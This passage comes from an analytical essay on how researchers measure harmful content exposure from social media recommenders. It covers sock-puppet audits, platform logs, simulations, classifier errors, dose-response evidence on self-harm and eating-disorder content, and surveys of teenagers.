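For *Exploring what children can see on social media in Mexico* (2026), Revealing Reality's researchers tried to make their puppet accounts more realistic by modelling them on real children. They interviewed 12 children and built accounts around five themes, including depression, violence and eating disorders. Each account followed a sample of the accounts that a particular child followed. The researchers only scrolled for the first four days, liked and followed material on the theme for the next four, and searched for it in the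 last four. Each of the five main accounts was active for only about an hour in total.

One account was modelled on Helena, a 16-year-old who described a TikTok feed full of "sad things". The account's feed began with memes and singing clips. On day eight, after less than 40 minutes of use, TikTok showed it a video that explicitly referred to suicide. By day ten, almost every video was about sadness, anxiety or hopelessness. On another account, 10 of the 30 videos watched on day eight came from profiles promoting explicit subscription sites.

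Revealing Reality's researchers chose children whose experiences fitted the themes, and they say that the accounts illustrate "what can be shown – not what will be shown". 5Rights Foundation, the campaign group that co-published the research, is less careful in its press release, *TikTok, Instagram and X exposed Latin America's children to violent and sexualised content*. The release describes the behaviour as "ordinary use", although the researchers spent eight days liking, following or searching for a single theme.

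The study also can't show whether platforms protect accounts that give a child's real age. The main accounts used the adult ages the children had entered when signing up. Five more accounts used real ages, but these ran for only two days and engaged with harmful themes much earlier. Any difference between the two sets could come from the age or the schedule.

Howard and colleagues consider sock puppets most useful for the first 10 to 20 interactions on a new account, because invented behaviour becomes less realistic the longer it continues. This range comes from a workshop with three participants, so it is only a rule of thumb. By that standard, nearly all of the increase in the Dublin experiment happened after the puppets were no longer reliable.

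### Records from users and platforms

Researchers who use real people's data don't have to invent user behaviour. *Exploring YouTube's Recommendation System in the Context of COVID-19 Vaccines* (2023) compared real users' recommendations with those collected automatically from browsers without a history and from YouTube's data interface. Real users who searched for anti-vaccine videos received more pro-vaccine recommendations, and fewer irrelevant ones, than the automated methods returned.

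People can donate data by exporting their history or by installing a browser extension. An exported history often lists only what someone watched, so it leaves out recommendations they saw but ignored. An extension can record both the videos watched and the recommendations ignored, as in the two-week news experiment by Yu and colleagues. Extensions are expensive because developers must build and maintain them for different browsers and platforms, and a desktop extension misses whatever people watch on their phones.

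Finding the most exposed users is harder still. Hosseinmardi and colleagues used a commercial panel that recorded the desktop browsing of 87,988 Americans over 15 months. They found only 90 heavy viewers of far-right news among the panel's regular YouTube viewers. At that rate, a study with 1,000 donors would include about one on average. If such people are also less willing to share their histories, it may include none. The study's averages could still be accurate, but it would provide almost no information about the small group that accounts for most harmful exposure.

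Platform logs largely solve this problem because they cover every user. They can also include the scores the system gave each item, which helps engineers find out why it recommended something harmful. The engineers start from a known case, remove or alter parts of the system, and check whether the item would still appear. Howard and colleagues call this debugging and rate its validity at 8.5.

A platform's logs don't record what someone sees on other platforms or how a video affected them. To learn about effects, the platform can ask users a short question at random moments, a method known as experience sampling, and match the answers to its logs. It also has to define when an item counts as "seen" and use that definition in every part of the app.

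The main difficulties with using logs are preparing them and getting access to them. A platform needs to start storing the relevant data months or years in advance, which creates a privacy risk. Outside researchers usually see only what the company chooses to release. *Systematic review: YouTube recommendations and problematic content* (2022) attributes weaknesses in existing research to restricted access and calls for YouTube to work with external researchers.

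Even with complete logs, researchers can't tell what users would have seen under a different system. A platform can find out by running an experiment, such as keeping a holdout group on the old system. Everyone else has to rely on statistical assumptions or a simulation.

### Simulated users

Holzleitner, Leitner and Jannach (2026), in *On the Sustainability of Fairness and Bias Interventions in Recommender Systems*, ran eight recommendation algorithms for about 50 rounds on four datasets of films, music and product ratings. Each round had four steps:

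1. The system retrains on all the ratings collected so far.
2. It recommends 30 items to each user.
3. Each user picks one of the 30 at random and gives it a rating, usually close to 4 out of 5.
4. The new ratings join the data for the next round.

The simulation tested whether the systems would increasingly favour popular items. On the Epinions dataset, each round added 8,485 ratings for 8,462 items, so random recommendations would give each item about one new rating per round on average. The popularity of recommended items rose markedly faster than that. Since the simulated users had no tastes and chose at random from their lists, the extra concentration must have come from the algorithms. Data from real users can't separate the effects of algorithms from those of users' tastes so cleanly.

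Holzleitner and colleagues also tested two methods for reducing this bias by re-ranking the lists. On a large film dataset, the benefit lasted for the whole simulation, but only when the re-ranking was fairly strong. On Epinions, where the typical item has few ratings, re-ranking sometimes did little. None of their metrics measures harmful content, but researchers could use the same procedure with a harm label in place of popularity.

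The results depend more on the assumption that users choose at random when the simulation runs longer or starts with fewer real ratings. The Amazon Music dataset begins with about 10 real ratings per user, so after 50 rounds it has roughly five simulated ratings for every real one. The large film dataset begins with 96 per user, so after the same number of rounds it has about one simulated rating for every two real ones.

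Researchers can use language models to simulate users who respond to the content itself instead of choosing at random, as in the simulated Twitter feeds of Li, Wertz and colleagues. They can record each choice and prompt the model for a reason. But they can't assume that the model would become bored, distressed or drawn in over several weeks as a person might. The model also has no access to earlier sessions unless the researchers include them in the prompt, and they would then need to check whether it responds to that history as a person would. The number of judgements also grows quickly. If 1,000 simulated users each judge 20 items in each of 30 rounds, the model has to make 600,000 judgements.

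Facebook has gone further with a simulation called WW, in which bots trained to imitate users interact through the platform's real code, without any contact with people. Howard and colleagues doubt that such bots would stay realistic over long periods. Researchers could test any simulated user by giving it the first half of a real person's history and comparing its later choices with the second half. A simulation that fails this test could still help find software faults, but I would put little weight on its estimates of cumulative exposure.

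### Does the algorithm or the viewer drive harmful viewing?

Sock puppet accounts that follow a fixed rule leave out users' choices, while viewing records mix those choices with the system's influence. Much of the dispute over YouTube comes from this difference.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube's recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained about 100,000 sock puppets, each on 100 videos from one of five political positions, from very left to very right. Each puppet then followed YouTube's "up-next" recommendations for up to 20 steps. The researchers checked the recommended videos against lists of 4,150 "problematic" channels, which include conspiracy and white-identity channels but also socialist and religious conservative ones.

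The share of recommendations from these channels rose from 1.2% at the first step to 2.5% at the tenth, and 36.1% of puppets encountered at least one such recommendation. The published totals add up to about 90,000 problematic recommendations, or 0.9 per puppet, so the puppets that encountered any had about 2.5 each. If the recommendations had been distributed randomly among puppets, about 59% would have encountered at least one. Exposure was therefore somewhat concentrated, even among puppets that all followed the same rule.

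The videos' political slant hardly changed. On a scale from −1 to +1, it moved from −0.75 to −0.79 for very-left puppets and from 0.77 to 0.79 for very-right ones. An earlier version of the paper, *YouTube, The Great Radicalizer?* (2022), reported that YouTube directs users to "increasingly radical content". The published version finds no meaningful increase in extremity, and the concern that remains is mainly about the problematic channels.

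Hosseinmardi and colleagues instead compared recommendations with what real people watched. They took the histories of 125 people from their panel, 93 of them from a group that watched far-right news. For each person, four bots watched the same 60 videos from that person's history. One bot then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched. The other three followed recommendations. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another chose a random video from the sidebar, and the third chose a random video from the Homepage.

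On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than the real person's. The gap was largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. For the bot that took the top sidebar video, each far-right video in the first 60 widened the gap by about 0.003 on the study's partisanship scale. Thirty such videos would widen it by about 0.09, slightly more than one standard deviation. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' own preferences mostly determine what they watch.

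Both sets of findings can be true. Suppose far-right channels make up half of what someone watches, but only 20% of what they would see by passively following recommendations. Following recommendations would then moderate that person's viewing. The same system could still recommend a conspiracy channel to a centrist who would never have looked for it.

The comparison with real histories is also weakened because people's actual viewing already reflects the recommendations they accepted. Haroon and colleagues cite an estimate that recommendations drive 70% of what people watch on YouTube. If past recommendations had changed someone's tastes, this method would count the change as the person's own preference. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The study is good evidence that passively following YouTube's recommendations leads to less partisan viewing than heavy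 partisans' actual viewing, but it doesn't show what those people would have watched if YouTube had never had a recommender.

In a later experiment, *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), real people chose videos from either slanted or balanced recommendations. The slanted ones had little effect on polarisation. This counts against rapid radicalisation, but a short experiment can't rule out slower changes.

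Audits have also produced conflicting results about which political side YouTube favours. Haroon and colleagues found signs of a right-wing bias, whereas *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) reached the opposite conclusion using 360 bots. Each bot had its own Google account, linked to a separate phone number, while Haroon and colleagues' puppets were signed out. The two audits also classified political content differently, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

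Another possibility is that some content simply attracts more engagement. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* tested this by modelling what bots would have seen if recommendations depended only on figures such as views, likes and follower counts, then comparing that with what they actually saw. Researchers could use the same comparison for harmful content.

On current evidence, users' choices seem to explain most heavy partisan viewing on YouTube, while recommendations expose a minority of other users to channels they hadn't sought out. But partisan viewing is a poor measure of harm, and the relative influence of choices and recommendations could be different for self-harm or eating-disorder videos.

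### When the classifier is wrong

All these methods need a way to label what people saw, and labelling errors can change the results. Suppose a fraction *p* of videos is truly harmful. A classifier flags a fraction *s* of the harmful videos (its sensitivity) and a fraction *f* of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Then

flagged share = *s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*) = *f* + (*s* − *f*) × *p*.

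If two groups have the same error rates, subtracting one flagged share from the other cancels the first *f*. A true difference Δ between the groups therefore appears as (*s* − *f*) × Δ. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a true difference of 4 percentage points appears as 3.

False positives matter most when harmful content is rare. In the 30-round YouTube experiment, the classifier flagged 0.93% of Up-Next recommendations to untreated puppets. If its false-positive rate were 0.5%, about half of those flags would be wrong. At the same rate, only about 5% of flags would be wrong on the Homepage, where the classifier flagged 8.48% of recommendations.

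Such errors can also make an intervention look weaker than it is. If a tool lowers the flagged share from 0.93% to 0.72%, harmful recommendations appear to fall by 23%. But if false flags make up 0.5 percentage points of each figure, the true share falls from 0.43% to 0.22%, or by about half.

The formula fails if the error rates differ between groups. If the false-positive rate is 0.5% in one group and 0.8% in the other, measured exposure differs by about 0.3 percentage points even when both groups see the same small amount of harmful content. Error rates can easily differ when an intervention changes the topics people watch, since classifiers make more mistakes on some topics than on others.

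Error rates can also change during a session. In Haroon and colleagues' audit, the share of problematic recommendations began to fall after the tenth step. They think this is probably because the puppets had reached channels that weren't on the lists. If so, sensitivity fell, but actual exposure may not have.

Some errors recur because a user keeps watching the same kind of video. Suppose each user sees 600 recommendations over 30 rounds, and the average false-positive rate is 0.5%. Users would then get three false flags on average, and if the errors were independent, nearly everyone would get between zero and seven.

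Now suppose the classifier mislabels boxing as violence. Boxing fans make up 5% of users, and the classifier wrongly flags 10% of their recommendations and none of anyone else's. The average is still three false flags per user, but each boxing fan has 60. A study of how exposure is distributed would wrongly identify a small group of users as heavily exposed to violence.

More rounds don't solve this. Random variation in a user's count grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so its effect on their cumulative share shrinks. A persistent error grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so its effect on the share stays the same. Measuring net change removes the error only if the user's mix of videos stays the same. If the system recommends more boxing videos each week, the growing number of false flags will look like growing harm.

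Missed videos can accumulate in the same way. Some TikTok posts in the Mexican study appeared to avoid moderation by using coded language, misspellings or text overlays. If someone moves towards a community that writes like this, their measured exposure could fall while their real exposure rises. Platforms face a related problem because the harmful items still in circulation are the ones their moderation systems missed. Howard and colleagues therefore recommend evaluating recommendations with a different classifier, preferably a more accurate one.

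Checking labels by hand helps, but reviewers often disagree about what counts as harmful, and treating the majority's answer as the truth makes a classifier look more accurate than it is. Small samples also give imprecise estimates. If a classifier wrongly flags 5 of 1,000 harmless videos, the 95% confidence interval for its false-positive rate runs from about 0.2% to 1.2%. If it flags 0.93% of videos in a study, less than a quarter of those flags could be wrong, or all of them could be.

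Reviewing the flagged videos directly is more efficient. A random sample of 200 gives the proportion of correct flags to within about seven percentage points. Researchers need a separate sample of unflagged videos to estimate how many harmful ones the classifier missed. They should also review extra videos from the users with the highest counts, where persistent errors are most likely to show up.

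## Does more exposure cause more harm?

Even a perfect classifier only counts what people saw, so researchers need to know how harm grows with exposure before they treat cumulative exposure as a measure of harm. Medical researchers call this a dose-response relationship. Here, the dose is the amount of harmful content someone sees over a period, and the response is a change in the person, such as worse body image or a stronger urge to self-harm.

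Harm might rise in proportion to views, as Meta assumes, or only once exposure passes a threshold. If the threshold is 30 videos a month, cutting someone's exposure from 35 to 25 prevents all of the harm, while cutting a heavier user's from 100 to 80 may prevent very little. A study that only compares exposed people with unexposed people can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Even if harm rises steadily with exposure, that doesn't prove the exposure causes it. Suppose 200 of 1,000 teenagers are distressed, and sad videos have no effect on anyone. Distressed teenagers spend longer on these videos, so the recommender fills the feeds of 120 of them (60%) with sad videos, compared with 80 of the 800 who aren't distressed (10%). Of the 200 teenagers with heavy exposure, 120 (60%) are distressed, compared with 80 (10%) of the 800 without it. The videos appear to make distress six times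 as common, but the distress caused the exposure. This is reverse causation, and any recommender that learns from behaviour is likely to produce some of it.

### Distressed users see more harmful content

*Does TikTok contribute to eating disorders?* (Griffiths, Harris et al., 2024) analysed 1.03 million videos that TikTok delivered over one month to 42 people with eating disorders and 49 healthy people. The patients' feeds contained 146% more appearance-focused videos, 142% more exercise videos and 335% more dieting videos than the healthy group's. They also contained about 44 times as many "toxic" videos (4,343% more), which resemble pro-anorexia material. This ratio is presumably so large because healthy users see almost none.

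The patients' likes don't explain most of their greater exposure to dieting videos. In their review *TikTok and Eating Disorders*, Griffiths, Hondrogiannis and Brittain (2026) note that patients were much more likely to see these videos but only slightly more likely to engage with them actively. They suspect that TikTok responds to passive signals such as watch time.

In the 2024 data, patients whose feeds leaned further towards this content also had more severe symptoms, which is consistent with a dose-response relationship. A later analysis didn't find one. *Blurring the Boundaries* (Griffiths, Martyn and colleagues, 2026) also studied a month of TikTok records from 42 patients, 76% of them with anorexia, who may well be the same people as in the 2024 data. TikTok delivered an average of 5,871 videos to each patient, including 39 with pro-eating-disorder hashtags. Symptom severity had a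 correlation of −0.01 with the number of these hashtagged videos and 0.08 with their share of the feed.

With only 42 people, a correlation near zero has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.3. The result is evidence against a strong relationship among people who are already ill, but a modest one could exist. The hashtags probably missed a lot of harmful content. The researchers examined 250 posts tagged as eating disorder *recovery*, and half contained material that reinforces eating disorders, such as calorie counts or romantic portrayals of starvation. The average patient also received 139 recovery videos. If half of those were harmful, the true number of harmful videos per patient would be closer to 109 than 39. Random errors in measuring exposure tend to make a real relationship harder to detect.

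Meta found a similar pattern on Instagram. According to Reuters' *Instagram shows more ‘eating disorder adjacent’ content to vulnerable teens* (2025), the company surveyed 1,149 teenagers during the 2023–24 school year, then sampled the posts they saw over three months. For the 223 who often felt bad about their bodies after using Instagram, 10.5% of those posts were "eating disorder adjacent", compared with 3.3% for the others. This category included prominent displays of chests, buttocks or thighs, and explicit judgements of body types. Instagram's rules allow such posts, so this exposure would not appear in its prevalence figures.

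The Instagram study is strong evidence about exposure because Meta's researchers looked at posts from real feeds. But they sampled those posts after the survey, which makes the study weak evidence about cause. The posts they sampled can't have produced feelings the teenagers had already reported, although earlier posts might have. The researchers stressed that they hadn't shown that Instagram made anyone feel worse, and that some teenagers may have looked for this content.

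### What 32,000 pupils reported

*Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content*, by Bear, Soneson and colleagues, used a 2025 survey of 32,102 pupils aged 11 to 18 in England, mostly in Liverpool and Oxfordshire. Of those who answered the question, 34.5% had come across self-harm content in the past month. Among these exposed pupils, 66.2% said it had appeared in their feed or as a suggestion, and 7.5% said they had searched for it.

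The table compares three groups of pupils: those who saw the content only passively, those who only searched for it, and those who reported a mixture of routes. The odds ratios compare each group with unexposed pupils, after adjusting for factors such as age, gender and bullying.

| | Passive only | Search only | Mixed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of exposed pupils | 72.9% | 2.7% | 12.1% |
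| Saw it only "once or twice" | 59.2% | 30.4% | 29.6% |
| Odds ratio, depression score one standard deviation higher | 1.53 | 2.30 | 1.84 |
| Odds ratio, "often" lonely | 1.29 | 2.10 | 2.50 |

The model predicts exposure from symptoms, so the odds ratio of 1.53 means that more depressed pupils had higher odds of passive exposure, not that exposure raised anyone's risk of depression by half. The pupils who saw the most self-harm content also tended to be the most depressed and lonely. This pattern would be expected if exposure causes depression and loneliness, but also if depression and loneliness lead to exposure. A single survey can't show which is true, as Bear and colleagues acknowledge.

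In the University of Oxford's *New study reveals a third of adolescents have seen self-harm content online* (2026), Bear emphasises that many adolescents who encounter self-harm content aren't looking for it. The data support that, but a pupil who watched several videos about sadness last month might not know that these had led to today's suggestion, and would reasonably report that they hadn't looked for it.

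The survey also didn't define self-harm content, so a recovery story and a graphic image both count. In an earlier wave, about two-thirds of the pupils who explained why they searched for such content gave potentially positive reasons, such as finding support.

### Which comes first?

Following people over time helps establish whether exposure or harm came first. The review by Griffiths and colleagues describes a nine-week study of 252 female undergraduates, in which those with more disordered eating at the start later engaged more with restrictive dieting content on TikTok. This is direct evidence for reverse causation, although it doesn't rule out an effect in the other direction. Symptoms and engagement both rose over the nine weeks.

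The analysis mixed differences between people with changes within each person. This matters because someone with a long-standing eating disorder may have worse symptoms and see more dieting content every week, even if neither affects the other. Comparing each person's weeks of heavier exposure with their own lighter weeks removes these stable differences. A study of 229 Belgian girls over about nine months did this and found no significant effect in either direction between TikTok use and body image. But its sample was too small for this kind of comparison, and it measured total use rather than what the girls watched.

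Hamilton and colleagues (2025) found that adolescents' viewing of self-harm content was associated with weekly urges to self-injure and with self-injury itself. *Emotional Responses to Social Media and Non‐Suicidal Self‐Injury Among Adolescents* interprets this as a sign that exposure may be a near-term risk factor. Weekly data are much more informative than a yearly survey because they record exposure and injury close together in time. Still, a bad week could lead someone both to watch such videos and to hurt themselves. Showing that exposure came first would require daily or hourly records, and even those couldn't rule out a mood that preceded both.

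Distress can also reduce exposure. In *Social media use and prospective suicidal thoughts and behaviors among adolescents*, by Hamilton, Biernesser and colleagues, 100 adolescents in intensive treatment for depression and suicidality reported on their first month. Those who used social media less were at greater risk. NIHR Maudsley BRC's *Young people may temporarily withdraw from social media use* (2026) similarly reports that young people stop posting images on the day they self-harm. If people in crisis use social media less, a researcher who compares exposure and harm on the same day could wrongly conclude that harmful content is protective.

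Laboratory experiments avoid these problems by assigning the exposure at random. According to the Griffiths review, young women who watched pro-anorexia, appearance-focused or dieting videos reported lower body satisfaction and self-esteem afterwards. These experiments show that the content can cause short-term harm, but not whether the harm lasts until the next day or whether the hundredth video does more harm than the first.

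### Differences in vulnerability

A single dose-response curve for everyone would probably be misleading. The International's *Social Media Self-Harm Images Affect Vulnerable Teens* reports a study from Vienna in which adolescents with a history of self-injury looked at self-harm images sooner and for longer, and the images strengthened their urge to self-harm. A recommender that counts watch time would treat the longer look as interest, and could therefore show the most self-harm images to the people they hurt most.

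This overlap between exposure and vulnerability affects total harm, even when prevalence stays the same. If each person's vulnerability is the damage that one exposure does to them, then

average damage = average exposure × average vulnerability + covariance of exposure and vulnerability.

The covariance is positive when vulnerable people see more harmful content than others. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users are vulnerable, and each exposure gives a vulnerable user a 1% chance of a bad episode and has no effect on anyone else. If 10,000 harmful views are spread evenly, each person sees ten, and the expected number of episodes is 10. If vulnerable users instead see 3.2 times as many as the others, about the ratio in Instagram's study, they see 26 each, and the expected number of episodes rises to 26 even though prevalence is the same.

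A person can also be more vulnerable at some times than at others. *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content* describes a survey of about 5,280 people, in which 34.9% said that seeing or sharing self-harm content worsened their mood, 1.5% said that it improved their mood, and 52.8% said that the effect depended on how they felt at the time. About three-quarters of those who had self-harmed said that they had done so more severely because of what they saw online. This figure can't be applied to teenagers in general, because around 95% of the respondents had a history of self-harm.

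Some exposure seems to help. *Viewing self‐harm images on the internet and social media* (Susi, 2023) reviewed 15 studies. All 15 found harmful effects, and nine also found protective ones. The type of involvement may also matter. *Relationship of Social and Behavioral Characteristics to Suicidality in Community Adolescents* found that, among Korean adolescents who had self-harmed, those who had posted about it were more likely to have been suicidal. It found no such link for only seeing such posts, after accounting for other factors. Posting about self-harm may have been a symptom of a crisis already under way.

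Identifying vulnerable people in advance would be useful but is difficult. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers embrace complexity in social media and teen mental health* describes a study in which the effects of social media differed between adolescents and between platforms. The researchers looked for traits that predicted who would do badly and found none that were statistically reliable, possibly because the sample was small.

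### Changing the feed and measuring people

The most convincing evidence comes from experiments that randomly change users' real feeds and then measure the users themselves. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day experiment with 1,256 users of X during the 2024 US presidential campaign. A browser extension used a language model to detect posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards the other party, then reduced exposure to these posts for some participants and increased it for others.

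Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party on a scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Seeing fewer hostile posts raised their ratings by about two points, and seeing more lowered them by about two. Piccardi and colleagues compare this shift with roughly three years of change in American attitudes. It is small for any one person but large for ten days of rearranged posts.

Random assignment rules out reverse causation, and increasing and decreasing exposure had opposite effects. This is stronger evidence than most studies in this field provide. But three levels of exposure ("less", "usual" and "more") are too few to distinguish a straight line from a threshold, so the results don't give a full dose-response curve. The experiment also measured a political attitude, so it doesn't show whether self-harm videos have similar effects on mood. Ethics committees should not allow researchers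 to test this by adding such videos to teenagers' feeds.

Researchers could ethically *reduce* exposure, though. Facebook's trial of downranking borderline nudity had 37,000 heavily exposed users in each group but reported only what users saw and how they engaged. A platform could run the same design with self-harm content and ask users about their mood. If one in ten answered, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.07 standard deviations, which is very small. I would give one such trial more weight than another dozen Oxford-type surveys.

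Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, which began on 10 December 2025, is a less precise test. It removes dance clips and support groups along with harmful videos, so it can't isolate the effect of harmful exposure. Compliance may also be low. *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?* (Nowak, 2026) cites a survey in which only one in four teenagers planned to stop using social media. If only a quarter stopped, the average effect across all teenagers would be about a quarter of the effect on those who stopped.

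### Asking users what happened to them

A platform can also ask people about their experiences instead of counting harmful items. In 2021, Instagram ran an internal survey called the Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework (BEEF), which asked users about the past seven days. Arturo Béjar, a former safety manager at Meta, made some of the results public in 2023. Among users under 16, 13% said they had received unwanted sexual advances in that week, and 26% said they had seen hostility towards someone because of their race, religion or identity.

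These rates seem impossible to reconcile with a prevalence of a fraction of 1%, but much of the gap is arithmetic. Prevalence is a share of views, whereas the survey gives a share of people over a week. If a fraction *p* of views are harmful and everyone has the same exposure, the chance that someone sees at least one harmful item in *n* views is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Someone who sees 300 items a day sees 2,100 a week. If 0.1% of those items are harmful, 88% of such users would see something harmful each week, and if 0.01% are, 19% would. Only about one view in 7,000 has to be harmful for the weekly figure to reach 26%. A tiny share of harmful views and a large share of users who see one each week can therefore both be correct, and an executive who cites only the share of views gives a poor impression of how likely a teenager is to see something harmful in a week.

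Together, the two measures also help show how exposure is distributed. If prevalence is 0.1% but only 10% of people report seeing anything harmful in a week, either the harmful views are concentrated among a few users or many people don't notice or mind them.

The survey and prevalence also define harm differently. In the survey, users decide for themselves what counts as a bad experience, and much of what they report breaks no rule. Sexual advances often arrive in private messages, which a sample of feed views would miss. The survey also misses things that prevalence includes, such as prohibited posts that the user enjoyed.

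### Internal data at the Meta trial

Béjar testified in August 2026, when a coalition of US states took Meta to trial in California over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on young people. *Ex-Meta Staffer Testifies Daughter, 14, Was Prey on Instagram* (Mekelburg and Poritz, 2026) reports his testimony that executives were well aware of "significant harms" to young users but repeatedly failed to make changes that had a measurable effect. He also told the jury that strangers had asked his daughter for sex after she joined Instagram at 14.

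Meta denied wrongdoing and said it had continuously improved its tools for protecting children. In the Associated Press' *Meta defends its child safety efforts* (2026), the company says it has long protected its youngest users. In 2023, it had replied more specifically that surveys of users' perceptions had led it to create features such as warnings about hurtful comments.

Safety features can work only if people use them. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, testified that few teenagers knew of one such feature, according to CNA's *Instagram head Mosseri, at children's addiction trial* (2026). A list of safety tools is therefore poor evidence that users are protected unless the platform also reports how many people use the tools and how their experiences change.

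The testimony is relevant to what Meta knew about how often bad experiences occurred, but it doesn't establish how much harm they caused. Both sides also had a lot at stake, since the possible penalties ranged from $193 billion to $1.4 trillion.

### How far can surveys be trusted?

Outside researchers can run such surveys without access to a platform's data. *Risks faced by teens online vary by platform, study shows* (Medzerian, 2026) describes one published in September 2026 by researchers at Stanford, the University of Southern California and New York University. The researchers asked 472 American teenagers about 20 platforms, including email and text messages. Unwanted contact and sexual advances were most common on Snapchat. Instagram tended to have more unwanted sexual images, violent images and posts that made teenagers feel worse about themselves.

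The survey also asked about offline experiences. In an earlier version with 482 teenagers, *Measurement of American adolescents’ experiences of online harms* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13.5% had seen unwanted sexual images online in the past four weeks, compared with 2.0% offline. For violent imagery, the rates were 10.5% and 1.6%. However, more teenagers reported bullying in person than on any one platform.

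One objection to surveys is that small changes in wording can matter more than the thing being measured. These three surveys all asked teenagers about self-harm content:

| Survey | What they reported seeing | Period | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bear and colleagues, ages 11–18, England | Any content about self-harm | Past month | 34.5% |
| Molly Rose Foundation, ages 13–17, UK | High-risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder content | Past week | 34% |
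| Lee and colleagues, ages 13–17, US | Content encouraging self-harm, online | Past four weeks | 9.6% |

The second row comes from *Is the Online Safety Act reducing teens’ exposure to harmful content?* (2026), by the Molly Rose Foundation, a British suicide-prevention charity. It covers the shortest period, but its definition includes four subjects. American teenagers may see less of this content than British ones, but "encouraging self-harm" is also a much narrower description than "about self-harm". The percentages don't measure the same thing, so they aren't directly comparable.

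Memory is another weak point, because people forget mild experiences and sometimes place an event from last month in the past week. Distressed people may also remember or interpret their use differently. In the 2024 TikTok study, patients reported much more difficulty stopping their use of the app than healthy users did, yet the two groups' records showed statistically identical amounts of use. When the same person reports both exposure and mood, a link between the two may partly reflect how that person answers questions. epocrates' *Social media use tied to health and development risks in youth* (2026), which summarises a meta-analysis of 153 longitudinal studies, notes that associations with depression were strongest when children or parents reported the measures.

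Small samples limit what a survey can show about any one platform. Under simple random sampling, the 9.6% figure in the American survey would have a margin of error of about 2.6 percentage points. For a platform that 150 of the teenagers use, the margin would be nearly five points.

The best reply to these objections is that many of the errors stay similar when researchers repeat the same questions. If teenagers always over-report by a fifth, a fall from 30% to 20% is still a fall of a third. Shortly before the UK's Online Safety Act took effect, Molly Rose Foundation's *Half of girls saw high risk suicide, self-harm, depression or eating disorder* found that 49% of girls had seen high-risk content in a week. When the foundation repeated the survey after the Act took effect, the share was 47%. The first survey covered 1,897 teenagers in 20 schools, so the two-point fall could be due to chance.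 The results rule out a dramatic improvement but not a small one.

Surveys can also be useful to people who disagree about what causes harm. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt considers social media a leading driver of the teenage mental health crisis, while Jeff Hancock of Stanford thinks it is one of many contributors and has benefits too. They nevertheless agree in *What if Social Media Companies Competed on Safety, Like Car Companies?* (Haidt, Hancock and Lim, 2026) that someone should measure harms on each platform, so that companies have a reason to compete on safety.

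An unwanted sexual advance is bad whether or not it leads to depression, so researchers can count it as a harm without measuring how outcomes change with exposure. It is harder to tell whether a platform causes effects such as lost sleep. In the American survey, 42.8% of TikTok users blamed TikTok for lost sleep and 28.3% of Instagram users blamed Instagram, but teenagers who already sleep badly may be the ones who use TikTok late at night.

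## How should different kinds of harm be reported together?

In the American survey of 20 platforms, Snapchat had the most unwanted sexual advances, while Instagram tended to have more unwanted images. To say which platform is worse overall, someone has to decide how many unwanted images are as bad as one unwanted advance. Such choices often go unstated in reports on recommender harm.

### What a harm measure has to specify

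Two figures for harm can differ in at least seven ways:

- the category of harm, such as hate or self-harm
- its severity
- the amount, as a count or a share
- the timing, such as one evening or a whole year
- the recommendation surface, such as YouTube's Homepage or its Up-Next queue
- the user group, such as under-16s
- whether the user wanted the content

Lubin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Media Harm Abatement*, reviewed court cases and legislation and found three categories of harm besides content: excessive use, harmful contact, and misuse of someone's information or likeness. The share of a feed that is harmful doesn't measure the other three.

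Instagram's internal survey also covered other harms to 13- to 15-year-olds. Besides the 13% who received an unwanted sexual advance in a week, 21% saw something that made them feel worse about themselves, 19% received unwanted sexual content, 11% said they were bullied, 8% saw self-harm content and 4% were offered drugs. These figures add up to 76%, but many teenagers probably had more than one of these experiences. The share who had at least one could be anywhere from 21% to 76%, so a platform needs to calculate it from the individual answers.

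Whether someone wanted the content can change from one exposure to the next. In the survey described in *Experiences of Social Media Platforms’ Policies and Restrictions Related to Self-Harm Content*, 43% said they always or often saw self-harm content by accident, and 28% said they often or mostly saw it on purpose. But 83% had at some point seen it without searching for it, so many of those who looked for it had also come across it by accident. Content that people want can still harm them, so recording whether it was wanted can't replace recording severity.

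Reporting every combination quickly becomes impractical. Six categories of harm, three levels of severity, two surfaces, five age groups and a split between wanted and unwanted content already make 360 figures. A readable report has to summarise these, and any summary loses some detail.

### Films, fan fiction and unwanted exposure

Kovacs and colleagues released two datasets in 2025 that let researchers study many kinds of sensitive content at once. The first combines MovieLens ratings with votes from Does the Dog Die?, a website where people report whether a film contains things that might upset someone. It covers 32,604 films, 162,541 users and 137 warnings. A warning applies if at least 75% of voters say it does. The second covers 306,111 stories and 1.3 million readers on the fan-fiction site Archive of Our Own, and sorts users' tags into 36 warnings.

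Neither dataset records which warnings a particular person wants to avoid. The amplification measure instead compares recommendations with the person's history, so a horror fan who keeps getting horror doesn't count as harmed. This works less well for people whose history contains no items with a given warning. To avoid dividing by zero, the calculation counts one anyway. A reader who has liked 50 stories, none about self-harm, therefore gets a baseline of about 2%. If 2% of their recommendations involve self-harm, the measure shows no amplification, although this reader may be trying to avoid the subject.

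The labels are also incomplete, because nobody had voted on 79% of the possible pairs of film and warning. A film may lack a warning only because few people have reviewed it.

Kovacs and colleagues summarise each user's results by averaging all the warnings. In the film data, this gives "Does someone fart or spit" the same weight as "Is someone sexually assaulted". The average can also rank systems differently than a single category does. In the fan fiction data, random recommendations were worst on average, but recommending the most popular stories increased pornography slightly more.

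### Severity weights can reverse a ranking

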